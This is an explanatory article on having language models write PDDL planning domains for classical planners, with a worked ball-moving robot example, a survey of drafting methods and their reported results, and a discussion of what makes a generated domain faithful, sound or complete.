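# Using language models to write world models for classical planning, and how to evaluate the results

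## Planning domains and why a language model would write them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a present situation to a desired one. Classical planning, its simplest and most studied form, assumes that every action has exactly one known result, that only actions change anything, and that the starting situation is fully known. A program that finds these sequences is called a planner. The same planner can handle stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and changing a tyre because it has no built-in information about any of them. For each subject, somebody must first write down which actions exist, when each one is possible and what each one changes. This formal description is called a planning domain, or action model, and the planner uses it as its model of the world.

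For about half a century, people mostly wrote planning domains by hand. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models write them from descriptions in ordinary English. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls judging the results "extremely difficult". A domain file can be valid code and let a planner produce plans, yet describe a slightly different world from the one its author intended.

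### States, actions and plans

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each fact applies a predicate, which names a property or relation, to particular objects. For example, at(ball1, left) means that ball 1 is in the left room. Any fact missing from the set is false.

Every action comes with three sets of facts. Its preconditions must hold before anyone can take the action, its add effects become true when someone takes it, and its delete effects become false. Oswald and colleagues write these as pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for an action a. The action is applicable in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if every precondition is among the facts of s. Taking it then gives the state

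s[a] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

or, in words, new state = old state minus delete effects plus add effects. The deletion comes before the addition, so a fact that appears in both sets ends up true. A fact that appears in neither carries over unchanged, which spares the author of a domain from recording that picking up one ball leaves all the others where they were.

A goal is a list of facts, and any state that contains them all satisfies it. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal, where each action is applicable in the state the previous ones produced. Most problems have many plans, often infinitely many, since a robot, for example, can move back and forth any number of times before reaching the goal.

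### The ball-moving domain in PDDL

Planning researchers write all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Ghallab, Howe and colleagues designed it for a 1998 planning competition, so that different planners could run on the same problems, and described it in its first manual, *PDDL* (1998). They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out advice to the planner about which action to try first.

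A task in PDDL takes up two files. Helmert, in *An Introduction to PDDL*, puts predicates and actions in the domain file, and objects, initial state and goal in the problem file. One domain file therefore serves any number of problems. Helmert's example is Gripper, a robot that carries balls between two rooms, which CSU Planning Repository's *AIPS98 Problems and Domains* lists among the domains of the 1998 competition. His robot has two arms and four balls to move. A smaller version, with one hand and two balls, is enough to show every part of the notation:

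```
(define (domain balls)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room ball)
  (:predicates
    (at-robot ?r - room)
    (at ?b - ball ?r - room)
    (carry ?b - ball)
    (free))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (at-robot ?from)
    :effect (and (at-robot ?to)
                 (not (at-robot ?from))))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
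    :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r) (free))
    :effect (and (carry ?b)
                 (not (at ?b ?r))
                 (not (free))))

  (:action drop
    :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (carry ?b) (at-robot ?r))
    :effect (and (at ?b ?r)
                 (free)
                 (not (carry ?b)))))
```

```
(define (problem two-balls)
  (:domain balls)
  (:objects left right - room
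            ball1 ball2 - ball)
  (:init (at-robot left)
         (at ball1 left) (at ball2 left)
         (free))
  (:goal (and (at ball1 right) (at ball2 right))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which a planner replaces with objects from the problem file. An effect inside (not ...) is a delete effect; PDDL has no separate delete list. The types room and ball replace the predicates ROOM and BALL in Helmert's version, and Ghallab and colleagues treat a type as a predicate whose truth never changes. The :requirements line declares which features of the language the file uses, here only typing and the basic kind of action described above, called STRIPS after a planner from 1971. PDDL also allows more complex effects, as in the manual's example, where moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it.

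Seven actions bring both balls to the right-hand room:

| Step | Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial state) | at-robot(left), at(ball1, left), at(ball2, left), free |
| 1 | pick ball1 left | at-robot(left), carry(ball1), at(ball2, left) |
| 2 | move left right | at-robot(right), carry(ball1), at(ball2, left) |
| 3 | drop ball1 right | at-robot(right), at(ball1, right), at(ball2, left), free |
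| 4 | move right left | at-robot(left), at(ball1, right), at(ball2, left), free |
| 5 | pick ball2 left | at-robot(left), at(ball1, right), carry(ball2) |
| 6 | move left right | at-robot(right), at(ball1, right), carry(ball2) |
| 7 | drop ball2 right | at-robot(right), at(ball1, right), at(ball2, right), free |

Step 1 illustrates the transition rule. The preconditions of "pick ball1 left" are at(ball1, left), at-robot(left) and free, and the initial state contains all three. Removing the delete effects, at(ball1, left) and free, leaves at-robot(left) and at(ball2, left), and adding carry(ball1) completes the new state. No "at" fact records where the ball is while the robot holds it, so "move" need not mention balls. Step 2 changes only the robot's position, and "drop" in step 3 adds an "at" fact that places the ball in the new room. In step 4 the robot moves back with an empty hand. Steps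 5 to 7 repeat the first three for the other ball, and the last state contains both goal facts.

No shorter plan exists. Each ball needs one pick and one drop, which makes four actions. The hand holds one ball at a time, so the robot must also cross to the right twice and come back once, which adds three more. Exactly two plans have this length, and they differ only in which ball goes first.

The problem's four objects give nine possible facts and so 2⁹ = 512 sets of facts, of which only 16 can be reached from the initial state. The three actions yield twelve concrete ones: four moves, four picks and four drops. Two of the moves lead from a room to itself. These are harmless, because moving from left to left deletes at-robot(left) and then adds it again.

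When people describe this task aloud, the effect they are most likely to leave out is the deletion of "free". *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a very natural description of picking up a block omits that the hand is then no longer empty, because any human listener infers it. A planner does not infer this, so without the deletion the one-handed robot could carry both balls at once.

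### What a planner and a plan validator do

A planner takes the two files, searches through the states that the actions can produce, and returns a plan if it finds one. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that most classical planners are sound and complete, meaning that any plan they return is logically correct and that they will return one if one exists. Many can also find a shortest plan, given enough time. Fast Downward, which is used repeatedly in the experiments on language models, has settings that guarantee a shortest plan and faster settings that do not.

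A plan validator takes a domain, a problem and a finished plan, and replays the plan one action at a time without searching. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the standard validator, also called VAL. It began as a tool for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competing planners. VAL distinguishes executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold when that action is reached, and valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. Without step 4, the plan above is not executable, because the robot would have to pick up ball 2 in the left room while standing in the right one. Without step 7, it is executable but invalid, because the robot ends up holding ball 2.

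A sound planner produces plans that work in the world the domain file defines, and a validator confirms that they work there. Neither program has access to the task that the domain is supposed to describe.

### Why people wanted domains written for them

Writing a planning domain requires knowing both the subject and the formal language well, and few people do. *Framer* (Lindsay, Read and colleagues, 2017) called modelling a key bottleneck in the use of planners and of several other AI technologies. Programs that learn a domain from examples already existed by then, but they needed example plans in a machine-readable format, so the user still had to devise a formal notation first.

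Framer instead started from plain sentences, such as "Drive the red truck from location A to location B". A parser reduced each sentence to a verb and its objects, labeled by role (what moved, from where, to where). Framer then clustered sentences with similar verbs and roles, on the assumption that each cluster described one kind of action. It rewrote every sentence in a uniform notation and passed the resulting sequences to LOCM2, an older program that tracks each object's states through a sequence and uses them to build the actions' preconditions and effects.

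Lindsay and colleagues tried this on ten people with no knowledge of PDDL, who watched animations of three standard planning tasks and wrote 390 descriptions of single actions. Once the sentences were in the right groups, Framer produced a domain for all ten participants on the tyre-changing task and for eight on a parcel-delivery task, where the other two each needed one fix. The weak point was the text, because people left out objects involved in the action, most often the place something moved from, even though the instructions had asked for it. The experimenters had to request more information sixteen times. One participant mixed "onto" with "into", which the system's thesauruses did not list as synonyms. When an object was missing, Framer could only ask the user or cut the sequence in two at the gap.

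Hayton, Porteous and colleagues (2020), in *Narrative Planning Model Acquisition from Text Summaries and Descriptions*, worked from messier text, using plot synopses of films, plays and television series to build planning models for interactive storytelling. Their system found the characters and objects, replaced each pronoun with a name, and turned verbs into actions. It identified between 89% and 98% of the actions in ten synopses, but its default preconditions and effects recorded only the order of events. Each action got a predicate that permits the next one in the story, so in *The Jungle Book* the effect of "arrive" was "can-rescue", and "rescue" required "can-rescue". A planner given this domain can do little more than reproduce the synopsis in its original order until an author adds real conditions by hand, such as what a rescue needs. Four planning experts preferred versions that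 a person had tidied up over both the automatic and the hand-made ones, but they rated how well action names and objects fitted the story, so their ratings are not evidence about the causal content of the models.

### What changed in 2023

Both of these systems depended on what the text contained. A large language model also has general knowledge from its training, including facts people rarely write down, and it can write code-like notation directly.

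In April 2023, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 translate an English description of one task into a problem file, a step they regarded as a kind of machine translation. A human expert supplied the domain file, and a planner then found the plan. On twenty block-stacking tasks, the method solved 90% with a worked example in the prompt and none without one. In one problem file written without an example, GPT-4 invented a predicate, "empty", and left out the fact that one block was on the table.

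Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, used GPT-4 to write the domain itself. From short descriptions of 41 actions, in a household setting and two standard planning tasks, GPT-4 devised the predicates and wrote the preconditions and effects. Graduate students with PDDL expertise found 59 errors among more than 400 parameters and conditions. GPT-3.5, the previous generation, made over 350. Three of GPT-4's errors were in syntax, and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. A syntax checker would not have caught any of these 56.

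They reasoned that planning involves two jobs, working out what actions require and cause and putting actions in the right order, and that language models are better at the first because they are trained on so much text about the world. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, names two corresponding uses of a language model. It can act as a planner and propose the actions itself, or as a planning formalizer and write the PDDL that a separate program uses to plan.

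A planning domain written in this way is an explicit world model. AI researchers also use "world model" for something that exists only in the weights of a neural network, which may predict what happens after an action. A language model can do this too if a program repeatedly asks it for the next state. Neither has a list of preconditions to read, or a rule ensuring that the same action always has the same effect. Guan and colleagues object that predicting states this way adds a second source of error, whereas a symbolic model computes the outcome of a plan exactly. Repairing a precondition in a PDDL file also repairs it for every later plan, but a language model may repeat a mistake that someone corrected in an earlier plan.

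A drawback of an explicit domain file is that it contains only what someone or something has put there. In the household experiments, some instructions fixed an order, such as heating the potato before mashing it, which the existing predicates could not express. A classical planner would have needed additional predicates to follow the order, while GPT-4, planning by itself, followed it every time, even in plans that failed for other reasons. The classical planner also occasionally put a knife on the toaster when the task didn't require the knife, because nothing in the domain prohibited it.

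## How a language model turns a description into a planning domain

Every method begins with an English description of a kind of task and ends with a domain file. The language model may write the file in a single answer or piece by piece. It may also write several versions, from which a program picks one, or write the domain in another notation first. Agent systems such as *PDDLCoder* (2026) add rounds of checking and repair, but they also need a first draft.

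### The whole domain in one pass

The simplest prompt gives the model the whole description and asks for the whole domain file. *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for generated domains, uses this kind of prompt. The model sees all the actions together, which should help it choose predicates that suit every one of them. But it must also get the types, the predicates and each precondition and effect right in one answer, and a single undeclared name can make a planner reject the file. When Tantakoun and colleagues compared three ways of drafting, this one produced the fewest files that parsed.

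How well a model writes a domain in a single answer depends on the size of the domain and on whether the model reasons before writing. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) built an agent system and also tested plain prompts on the same inputs. They gave DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of ten domains from planning competitions and tried ten problems in each generated domain. When the prompt only asked for the domain file, a planner found plans for 53% of the problems with DeepSeek's domains and 71% with GPT-5-mini's. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step first, the figures rose to 86% and 84%.

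The Grippers domain in this test has 14 preconditions and effects, as many as the ball domain, and the bare request was enough for it. Barman, a domain about mixing cocktails, has 109, and the planner solved no problems in the domain generated from either prompt. These scores count plans that a planner found inside the generated domain, so a ball domain whose "pick" action failed to delete "free" would still score 100%.

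### One action at a time

In 2023 Guan and colleagues split the work by action. For each action they sent GPT-4 a separate prompt with five parts: instructions, one or two worked examples from another domain, a description of the setting, a description of the action, and a list of the predicates defined so far. The list starts empty and grows, because the model must name and explain every new predicate it uses. For the ball task, with "move" already written, this template gives a prompt like the following for "pick":

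```
INSTRUCTIONS
Write the preconditions and effects of one action in PDDL.
List each condition separately. No two predicates may share a name.

EXAMPLE FROM ANOTHER DOMAIN
[an action that picks up a block from a table, with its parameters,
preconditions, effects and new predicates]

A robot carries balls between rooms. It has one hand, which can hold one ball at a time. The object types are room and ball.

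ACTION
pick: the robot picks up a ball in the room where it is standing.

PREDICATES SO FAR (reuse these if you can, add others if you must)
1. (at-robot ?r - room): true if the robot is in room ?r
```

A correct answer has four parts:

```
Parameters:
1. ?b - ball: the ball to pick up
2. ?r - room: the room where the ball is

Preconditions:
(and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r) (free))

Effects:
(and (carry ?b) (not (at ?b ?r)) (not (free)))

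New predicates:
1. (at ?b - ball ?r - room): true if ball ?b is in room ?r
2. (carry ?b - ball): true if the robot is holding ball ?b
3. (free): true if the robot's hand is empty
```

A program adds the three new predicates to the list, so the prompt for "drop" shows four. Without the list, the model might write "drop" with a predicate called "holding". Picking up ball 1 would then make carry(ball1) true, but dropping it would require holding(ball1), which no action makes true. The robot could never put a ball down, even though each action would look sensible by itself.

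The limit of one ball at a time appears in the description of the setting, not in the sentence about the action. The model has to turn that limit into two pieces of code, the precondition (free) and the effect (not (free)). One of the two worked examples that Guan and colleagues used makes this easier. It shows the action of picking up a block, and its effects include that the hand is no longer empty. A model that follows this pattern gets the deletion in "pick" right without having to infer anything about hands.

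After the last action, Guan and colleagues ran the whole process again with the complete predicate list in every prompt, because the model may overlook, for instance, that a piece of furniture can be closed until it has written the action for opening one. They considered using a single prompt for all the actions, which might have given the model a better overall view. They rejected it partly because a long prompt might exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and partly because they needed room to continue the same conversation with corrections.

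Some corrections came from programs. Simple scripts checked for clashing names, unknown object types and keywords outside basic PDDL, and sent error messages straight back to the model. VAL's syntax checker caught misused predicates. Guan and colleagues reported 59 errors, of which three were syntax errors. That count excludes errors the scripts had already caught, so it understates how often GPT-4's first answers broke PDDL's syntax rules.

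People corrected the factual errors. Because every predicate comes with an English explanation, a language model can translate an action back into English for a reader who knows no PDDL. The reader's comment, for example that nobody can pick up an item after the robot has mashed it, becomes the next message in the conversation. In the experiment, experts wrote the comments, and GPT-4 needed 59 messages to fix 56 factual errors. One comment had to be repeated, and twice GPT-4 introduced a new error while fixing an old one. GPT-3.5, given GPT-4's errors to correct, did not fix them all and sometimes added new ones.

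GPT-4 made 59 errors, 53 of them in the household domain, which has 22 actions. It made four in the tyre-changing domain and two in the parcel-delivery domain, but both are standard competition domains that may have been in its training data. In the household domain, GPT-4 let the robot pick up an object with other things stacked on it, although the predicate for stacking was available. Its action for mashing food in a blender included contradictory effects, that the food was in the blender and that it was not. PDDL applies deletions before additions, so the food would stay in the blender.

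Guan and colleagues also tried minimal descriptions, which left GPT-4 to work out what each household action requires. It made about 45 errors, fewer than with the fuller descriptions, but the experts applied a looser standard. They checked whether the actions connected sensibly with each other, instead of checking whether each action respected the stated constraints, as they had with the fuller descriptions.

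Once the experts had corrected the domains, the planner Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all of the parcel-delivery tasks (48 tasks in total). GPT-4, planning by itself, solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the parcel-delivery tasks. The planner's results reflect the combined work of GPT-4 and the experts, and nobody measured how well the planner would have done with GPT-4's uncorrected drafts.

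### From types to effects

Guan and colleagues still supplied the object types and the list of actions. Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp (2024), in *NL2Plan*, had the model work these out as well. The user writes a few sentences, for instance that trucks move packages within a city and planes move them between cities. The model then goes through five steps:

1. It lists the types of object. A name such as Paris becomes the type "city".
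2. It arranges the types in a hierarchy and adds broader ones where they help. With "vehicle" above "truck" and "plane", one "load" action can serve both.
3. It lists the actions the task needs and describes each in English.
4. It writes each action in PDDL, using Guan and colleagues' procedure with the growing predicate list and the second round.
5. It writes the problem file.

A planner then looks for a plan. A user could enter the ball task as "My robot has one hand and should bring both balls to the right-hand room", and the model would have to work out the actions "pick", "move" and "drop" itself. Early mistakes carry over into later steps. For example, if the list of actions lacks "drop", no later step prompts the model to define it.

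Gestrin and colleagues let a second instance of the model, or a person, review each step once. The reviewing model uses a checklist of questions, such as whether the domain needs more types. In early tests the models accepted bad advice from other models too readily, so the worked example in each prompt contains partly wrong advice and an answer that follows only the good part. A program also checks the PDDL in the last two steps. After eight error messages on one action, the method stops trying to correct the action and keeps it with its flaws.

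NL2Plan with GPT-4 solved 10 of 15 tasks from four domains, while GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a planner solved 2. In two of NL2Plan's five failures, the planner found no plan and the system reported this. In the other three, the user would have received a wrong plan with no warning.

The three-way comparison by Tantakoun and colleagues included their own method, GRAN2PLAN, which divides the work into even smaller steps. For each action, the model first writes the parameters, then the preconditions given the parameters, and then the effects given both. In the "pick" action, it would already have written the precondition (free) when it decided what happens to the hand. GRAN2PLAN did about as well as plain action-by-action drafting, so the smaller steps brought no clear gain.

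### Several drafts and a choice between them

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different domain each time. Generating several drafts is easy, but a person or a program must then choose one without knowing the right answer.

One method is to vote among several drafts. Liu, Kong and colleagues had each model reason its way to three drafts, put them into a uniform layout, and kept the most common version. Compared with a single reasoned draft, voting raised the share of problems solved from 86% to 89% for DeepSeek-v4-flash but lowered it from 84% to 82% for GPT-5-mini. The changes were larger in Termes, a domain about a robot that builds towers, where the share rose from 67% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash and fell from 47% to 20% for GPT-5-mini. Voting can remove errors that differ from draft to draft, but not an omission that most drafts share,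 such as when two of the three versions of "pick" fail to delete "free".

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models*, used the model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and they scored a draft by adding up the logarithms:

S = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + ... + log p(w_L)

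where w₁ to w_L are the tokens of the draft. They kept the drafts with the highest S. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each additional token can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The method therefore tends to favour short files as well as typical ones, which is awkward when the commonest mistake is to leave an effect out.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 283 competition domains. For a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, choosing from eight drafts raised the success rate from 21.6% to 51.6%. With another Qwen model, the gains stopped at about 32 drafts. A file counted as a success if a PDDL validator accepted it, which doesn't mean that it described the domain correctly. Two of the chosen drafts printed as examples contain errors. In one, the action for stacking blocks leaves the lower block marked as clear, so the robot could put a second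 block in the same place. The other allows the robot to fetch something from a container only if the container is closed.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the chosen domains led to correct plans. With sixteen drafts from a small coding model, the plans were correct for every problem in five domains and for none in Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain. This all-or-nothing pattern is expected, because all the problems in a domain share one domain file, and a single wrong action in that file can make every plan wrong. After the selection, they had the model criticize and revise its own work over several rounds, which raised accuracy in Blocksworld to 81%.

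Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, selected single actions instead of whole files. They had several instances of a model each write a version of every action, then combined the versions freely. N instances writing M actions give Nᴹ possible domains, so ten instances writing the three actions of the ball domain would give 10³ = 1,000. The actions only fit together if they all use the same predicates, so Huang and colleagues fixed the predicate list in advance.

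Most combinations are useless, and trying them all takes time. To reduce their number, Huang and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They compared the numbers for an action's English description with those for its PDDL version and discarded versions whose numbers differed too much. They trained the encoder on reference domains for other tasks and on copies they had damaged by moving a predicate between preconditions and effects, negating one, removing one or adding a contradictory one. They then used a statistical method to set the cut-off, with a confidence level of 80% that it would keep a correct version.

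With ten instances, the filter reduced 31,483 combinations to 1,051, and the share for which a planner found a plan rose from 10.9% to 23.0%. But the number of solvable domains fell from 3,419 to 242, so the filter also discarded more than 90% of them. Nobody knows how many of the 242 described the task correctly, or how many of the discarded ones did. Huang and colleagues list the lack of a direct measure of domain quality as a limitation.

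The paper presents the variety of domains as an advantage in itself. When five business students with no knowledge of PDDL wrote looser descriptions of the same tasks, the number of solvable combinations before filtering rose to 8,039. For example, in a task about shelving books, some versions allowed the robot to stack only books of the same category, which is a reasonable reading of a vague request. But the count of solvable domains also includes domains with mistakes that still let a planner find a plan, and the method has only the similarity score to separate these from alternative readings.

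### Drafting in another notation first

Language models have seen far less PDDL in training than English or Python. Several groups have therefore asked the model to write in a more familiar form first. One candidate is a Python wrapper, a library that lets a programmer state types, predicates and actions as Python code. In it, the "pick" action looks roughly like this:

```
@action(Ball, Room)
def pick(self, b, r):
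    precond = [self.at(b, r), self.at_robot(r), self.free()]
    effect  = [self.carry(b), ~self.at(b, r), ~self.free()]
    return precond, effect
```

The ~ marks a deletion. The library can convert such code into PDDL by fixed rules. Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, tried this with Qwen3 models and got worse results than when they asked for PDDL directly, because the conversion failed more than half the time. Having the models write an English summary first, or write the domain file and the problem file in separate steps, did not help with block stacking and made results worse for parcel delivery. They also forced an older model to produce only text that PDDL's grammar allows. This eliminated syntax errors, but 98% of the files were still wrong. They ran each experiment only once.

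A larger study by an overlapping group reached the opposite conclusion about the wrapper. In *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation*, Kagitha, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted methods by the number of intermediate drafts and tested them on four open models, three times each. The model received a description of the task and of one problem and wrote both the domain and problem files. VAL then checked the resulting plan against the reference files. The main results cover the four models on block stacking and parcel delivery, eight combinations in all.

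Writing an English draft before the PDDL consistently lowered the share of correct plans. Drafting a free-form Python program that simulates the task gave similar results, with an occasional improvement. Drafting with the Python wrapper consistently helped, as long as the language model itself rewrote the Python as PDDL. When the library's fixed rules did the conversion instead, QwQ-32B's success rate on block stacking fell from 68% to 16%. The Python drafts often contained small errors, such as treating a dictionary of blocks as a list. The fixed converter fails on these errors, but a model can correct them as it rewrites the code. This also explains the poor 2025 result, which relied on the fixed converter.

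Writing a first draft in PDDL and then revising it based on the planner's error messages worked about as well as the wrapper, with each doing better in four of the eight combinations. Revision lost its advantage when the error messages were left out.

The improvement might have come from the additional attempt alone, since every extra draft uses more computation. To check this, Kagitha, Sun and colleagues generated two independent PDDL drafts and counted a problem as solved if either led to a correct plan. This favors the independent drafts, because a user without a reference domain could not tell which of the two to trust. They still did worse than one draft and a revision in three of four cases. However, as the number of blocks grew from 10 to 50, the methods with an intermediate draft started with higher accuracy than direct PDDL but fell more steeply, while direct PDDL lost at most 20%.

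*DUPLEX* (2026), by contrast, does not have the language model write any PDDL. The model only extracts information from the text into a structured form, and a script uses it to fill in a PDDL template, so the syntax is always correct. This works because the domain file already exists and only the problem file is missing, so the predicates are known in advance. A method that writes the domain file has no such template for the file's contents.

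### What each method receives in advance

The methods differ at least as much in their inputs as in how they draft the domain. The table lists what each method receives before or during drafting, besides the general description of the setting.

| Method | Predicate names | Action names | Parameters | Preconditions in words | Reference domain | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | no | yes | object types only | some | no | corrects the draft |
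| Gestrin and colleagues (NL2Plan) | no | no | no | only what the user happens to mention | no | optional |
| Huang and colleagues | yes | yes | no | some | for other tasks, to train the filter | optional choice at the end |
| Yu and colleagues | only as the text mentions them | yes | only as the text mentions them | yes | no | no |
| Tantakoun and colleagues | yes | yes | no | some | no | no |
| Kagitha, Sun and colleagues | only as the text mentions them | yes | yes | yes | only its action names and parameters | no |
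| Liu, Kong and colleagues | no | yes | yes | states before and after each action | no | no |

The "pick" action shows how much these inputs matter. Suppose the model receives the four predicates of the ball domain and the parameters, a ball b and a room r. Only four facts can then appear in the action: at-robot(r), at(b, r), carry(b) and free. Each fact may or may not be a precondition, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of preconditions. The action can add each fact, delete it or leave it alone, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible sets of effects. The model therefore has to find the right definition among 16 × 81 = 1,296, and the word "free" on the list is a strong hint that the state of the hand matters. In NL2Plan, the model must first come up with the action, its parameters and the idea of an empty hand.

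Some inputs are easy to miss. Liu, Kong and colleagues compare methods by whether they require predicates, a reference domain or a human expert, and report that their own requires none of these. However, their system receives the name and typed parameters of every action, which the comparison leaves out. Descriptions can also contain more information than they appear to. Liu, Kong and colleagues follow an earlier procedure in which a language model translates the reference domain into English and people check the result. They shortened the action descriptions, but these are still based on a finished domain, which a user who wants a new domain does not have.

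Researchers often supply these inputs so that they can score the generated domain. If the generated "pick" action takes a ball and a room while the reference version also takes a hand, a plan from one domain can't run in the other. Kagitha, Sun and colleagues therefore provide the action names and parameters from the reference domain. Huang and colleagues let their model choose its own parameters, and note that they therefore could not use the existing measures of equivalence.

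The reported numbers also measure different things. The 51.6% from Yu and colleagues is the share of domain files that a validator accepted. The agent system of Liu, Kong and colleagues reaches 95% with DeepSeek-v4-flash, measured as the share of problems for which a planner found some plan. The 68% from Kagitha, Sun and colleagues is the share of plans that also worked in the reference domain. NL2Plan's 10 out of 15 refers to whole tasks that started from a few sentences. Guan and colleagues counted errors, and their 59 corrections covered three domains, although Huang and colleagues cite them as the total for one. The language models range from GPT-4 in 2023 to models from 2026, so a higher number may reflect a newer model rather than a better method.

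Readers also can't adjust for differences in inputs by assuming that a method with more help should score higher. Liu, Kong and colleagues reran P&D-Tree, an earlier method that refines its drafts using the reference domain, on the same models and problems as their plain prompts. With GPT-5-mini, P&D-Tree solved 79% of the problems, while a single draft written after step-by-step reasoning, without the reference domain, solved 84%.

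## What makes a planning domain faithful

A planning domain is faithful to a task if it allows the action sequences that the task allows, and only those, with the right results. In more detail, for every starting situation that can arise in the task:

1. a sequence of actions is executable in the domain exactly when someone could carry it out in the task, and
2. the state at the end of the sequence contains the facts that would then be true, and no others.

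Faithfulness concerns only situations that can arise. It does not matter what the domain permits in the others, because nobody will plan from them. In the two-ball problem, for example, the unreachable sets of facts include some that put the robot in both rooms at once.

A parser can check whether the files are syntactically valid, and a planner can test whether the problem they define is solvable. Faithfulness depends on whether the files match what they are meant to describe, so no program that reads only the files can establish it. A faithful domain may also have no plan for a given goal. A one-handed robot cannot hold two balls, so a faithful domain has no plan for carrying both at once, and a domain that yields one is wrong.

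### Four copies with one edit each

Four altered copies of the ball domain keep these notions apart. Each differs from the original in a single precondition or effect, and all four parse. The altered lines are:

```
Copy 1   pick   :effect (and (carry ?b) (not (at ?b ?r)) (not (free))
                             (at-robot ?r))
Copy 2   pick   :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at-robot ?r))
Copy 3   move   :precondition (and (at-robot ?from) (free))
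Copy 4   pick   :effect (and (carry ?b) (not (free)))
```

In Copy 1, "pick" has an extra effect, that the robot is in the room. The precondition already requires this, so the extra effect never changes a state. Oswald and colleagues mention added effects that repeat a precondition as a reason not to judge a domain by counting its differences from another.

In Copy 2, "pick" no longer needs a free hand. The robot can pick up both balls, walk to the right-hand room once and drop them there, which takes five actions instead of seven. In the real task, the second "pick" fails because the hand is full. Copy 2 is over-permissive because it allows actions that the task forbids.

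Copy 3 has the opposite fault. It is over-restrictive, meaning that it forbids actions the task allows. Its "move" requires a free hand, so a robot holding a ball can only put it down again in the same room. No plan exists for the two-ball task, and only four of the sixteen states are reachable.

Copy 4 does not delete the ball's old location. After the robot has carried ball 1 to the right, the state contains both at(ball1, left) and at(ball1, right). The seven-action plan still runs to the end, and its last state still contains both goal facts. A planner that looks for a shortest plan returns one of the same two plans as before, and a robot that follows it completes the task. But once ball 1 is on the right, Copy 4 also allows the robot to go back and pick it up again on the left. A three-action plan achieves the impossible goal of having ball 1 in both rooms, and no plan can empty the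 left-hand room, because no action removes an "at" fact.

| Domain | Shortest plan for the two-ball task | When the robot follows it | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 actions | both balls arrive | yes |
| Copy 1 | 7 actions | both balls arrive | yes |
| Copy 2 | 5 actions | the second action fails | no, over-permissive |
| Copy 3 | none | | no, over-restrictive |
| Copy 4 | 7 actions | both balls arrive | no, over-permissive, with wrong results |

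### The planner's guarantee

The usual case for pairing a language model with a planner is that planners, unlike language models, do not make mistakes in their plans. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The planner's plan is correct for the model.
2. The model is faithful to the task.
3. So the plan is correct for the task.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 is very secure, since the planner is sound and a validator can check each plan. Premise 2 has no such support when a language model has written the domain, so the conclusion is only as reliable as premise 2. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging generated PDDL with plan validators alone, because a language model can write valid PDDL that has nothing to do with the user's instructions. With Copy 2, a planner finds the five-action plan and VAL confirms it, but the robot gets stuck at the second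 step.

Copy 2 can also produce a working plan. Every plan for the original domain is still a plan in Copy 2, so a planner that doesn't guarantee the shortest plan might return the seven-action one. Copy 4 yields a working plan even with a planner that guarantees the shortest. In both cases the conclusion is true although premise 2 is false, so a successful plan is weak evidence that the domain is right.

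Premise 2 is also stronger than the conclusion requires. To trust a plan, a user needs to know only that each step the domain allows is possible in the task and has the same result. Research on learning planning domains from records of executed plans has an exact version of this condition. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, call a model M′ safe with respect to the real model M if, for every state s and action a,

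pre_M′(a) ⊆ s implies pre_M(a) ⊆ s and a_M′(s) = a_M(s)

where a_M(s) is the state that a produces from s according to M. If the safe model allows an action in some state, so does the real one, and both lead to the same next state. Any plan made with a safe model therefore works in the real one.

Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, call the same property soundness and define its converse, completeness. They write T_M for the set of all transitions ⟨s, a, s′⟩ in a model M, where a is an action possible in state s and s′ is the state it leads to. M is sound with respect to the true model A if T_M ⊆ T_A, and complete if T_M ⊇ T_A. Every plan in a sound model is therefore a plan in the true model, and every plan in the true model is a plan in a complete one.

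Copy 1 is sound and complete, Copy 2 is only complete, and Copy 3 is only sound. Copy 4 is neither, because every "pick" in it leads to a state that the original never produces from the same starting point. A user needs soundness to trust a plan that the planner returns, and completeness to trust its answer that no plan exists. With Copy 3, that answer is wrong. Soundness alone is easy to get. Aineto and Scala point out that a model whose actions require every fact and its negation is trivially sound because it allows no actions.

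These definitions are slightly stricter than faithfulness because they cover every state, including unreachable ones. Suppose "pick" also required that the robot is not already carrying the ball. The new domain would lose a few transitions from states in which the hand is both free and holding the ball, so it would no longer count as complete. It would still be faithful, because those states can't arise.

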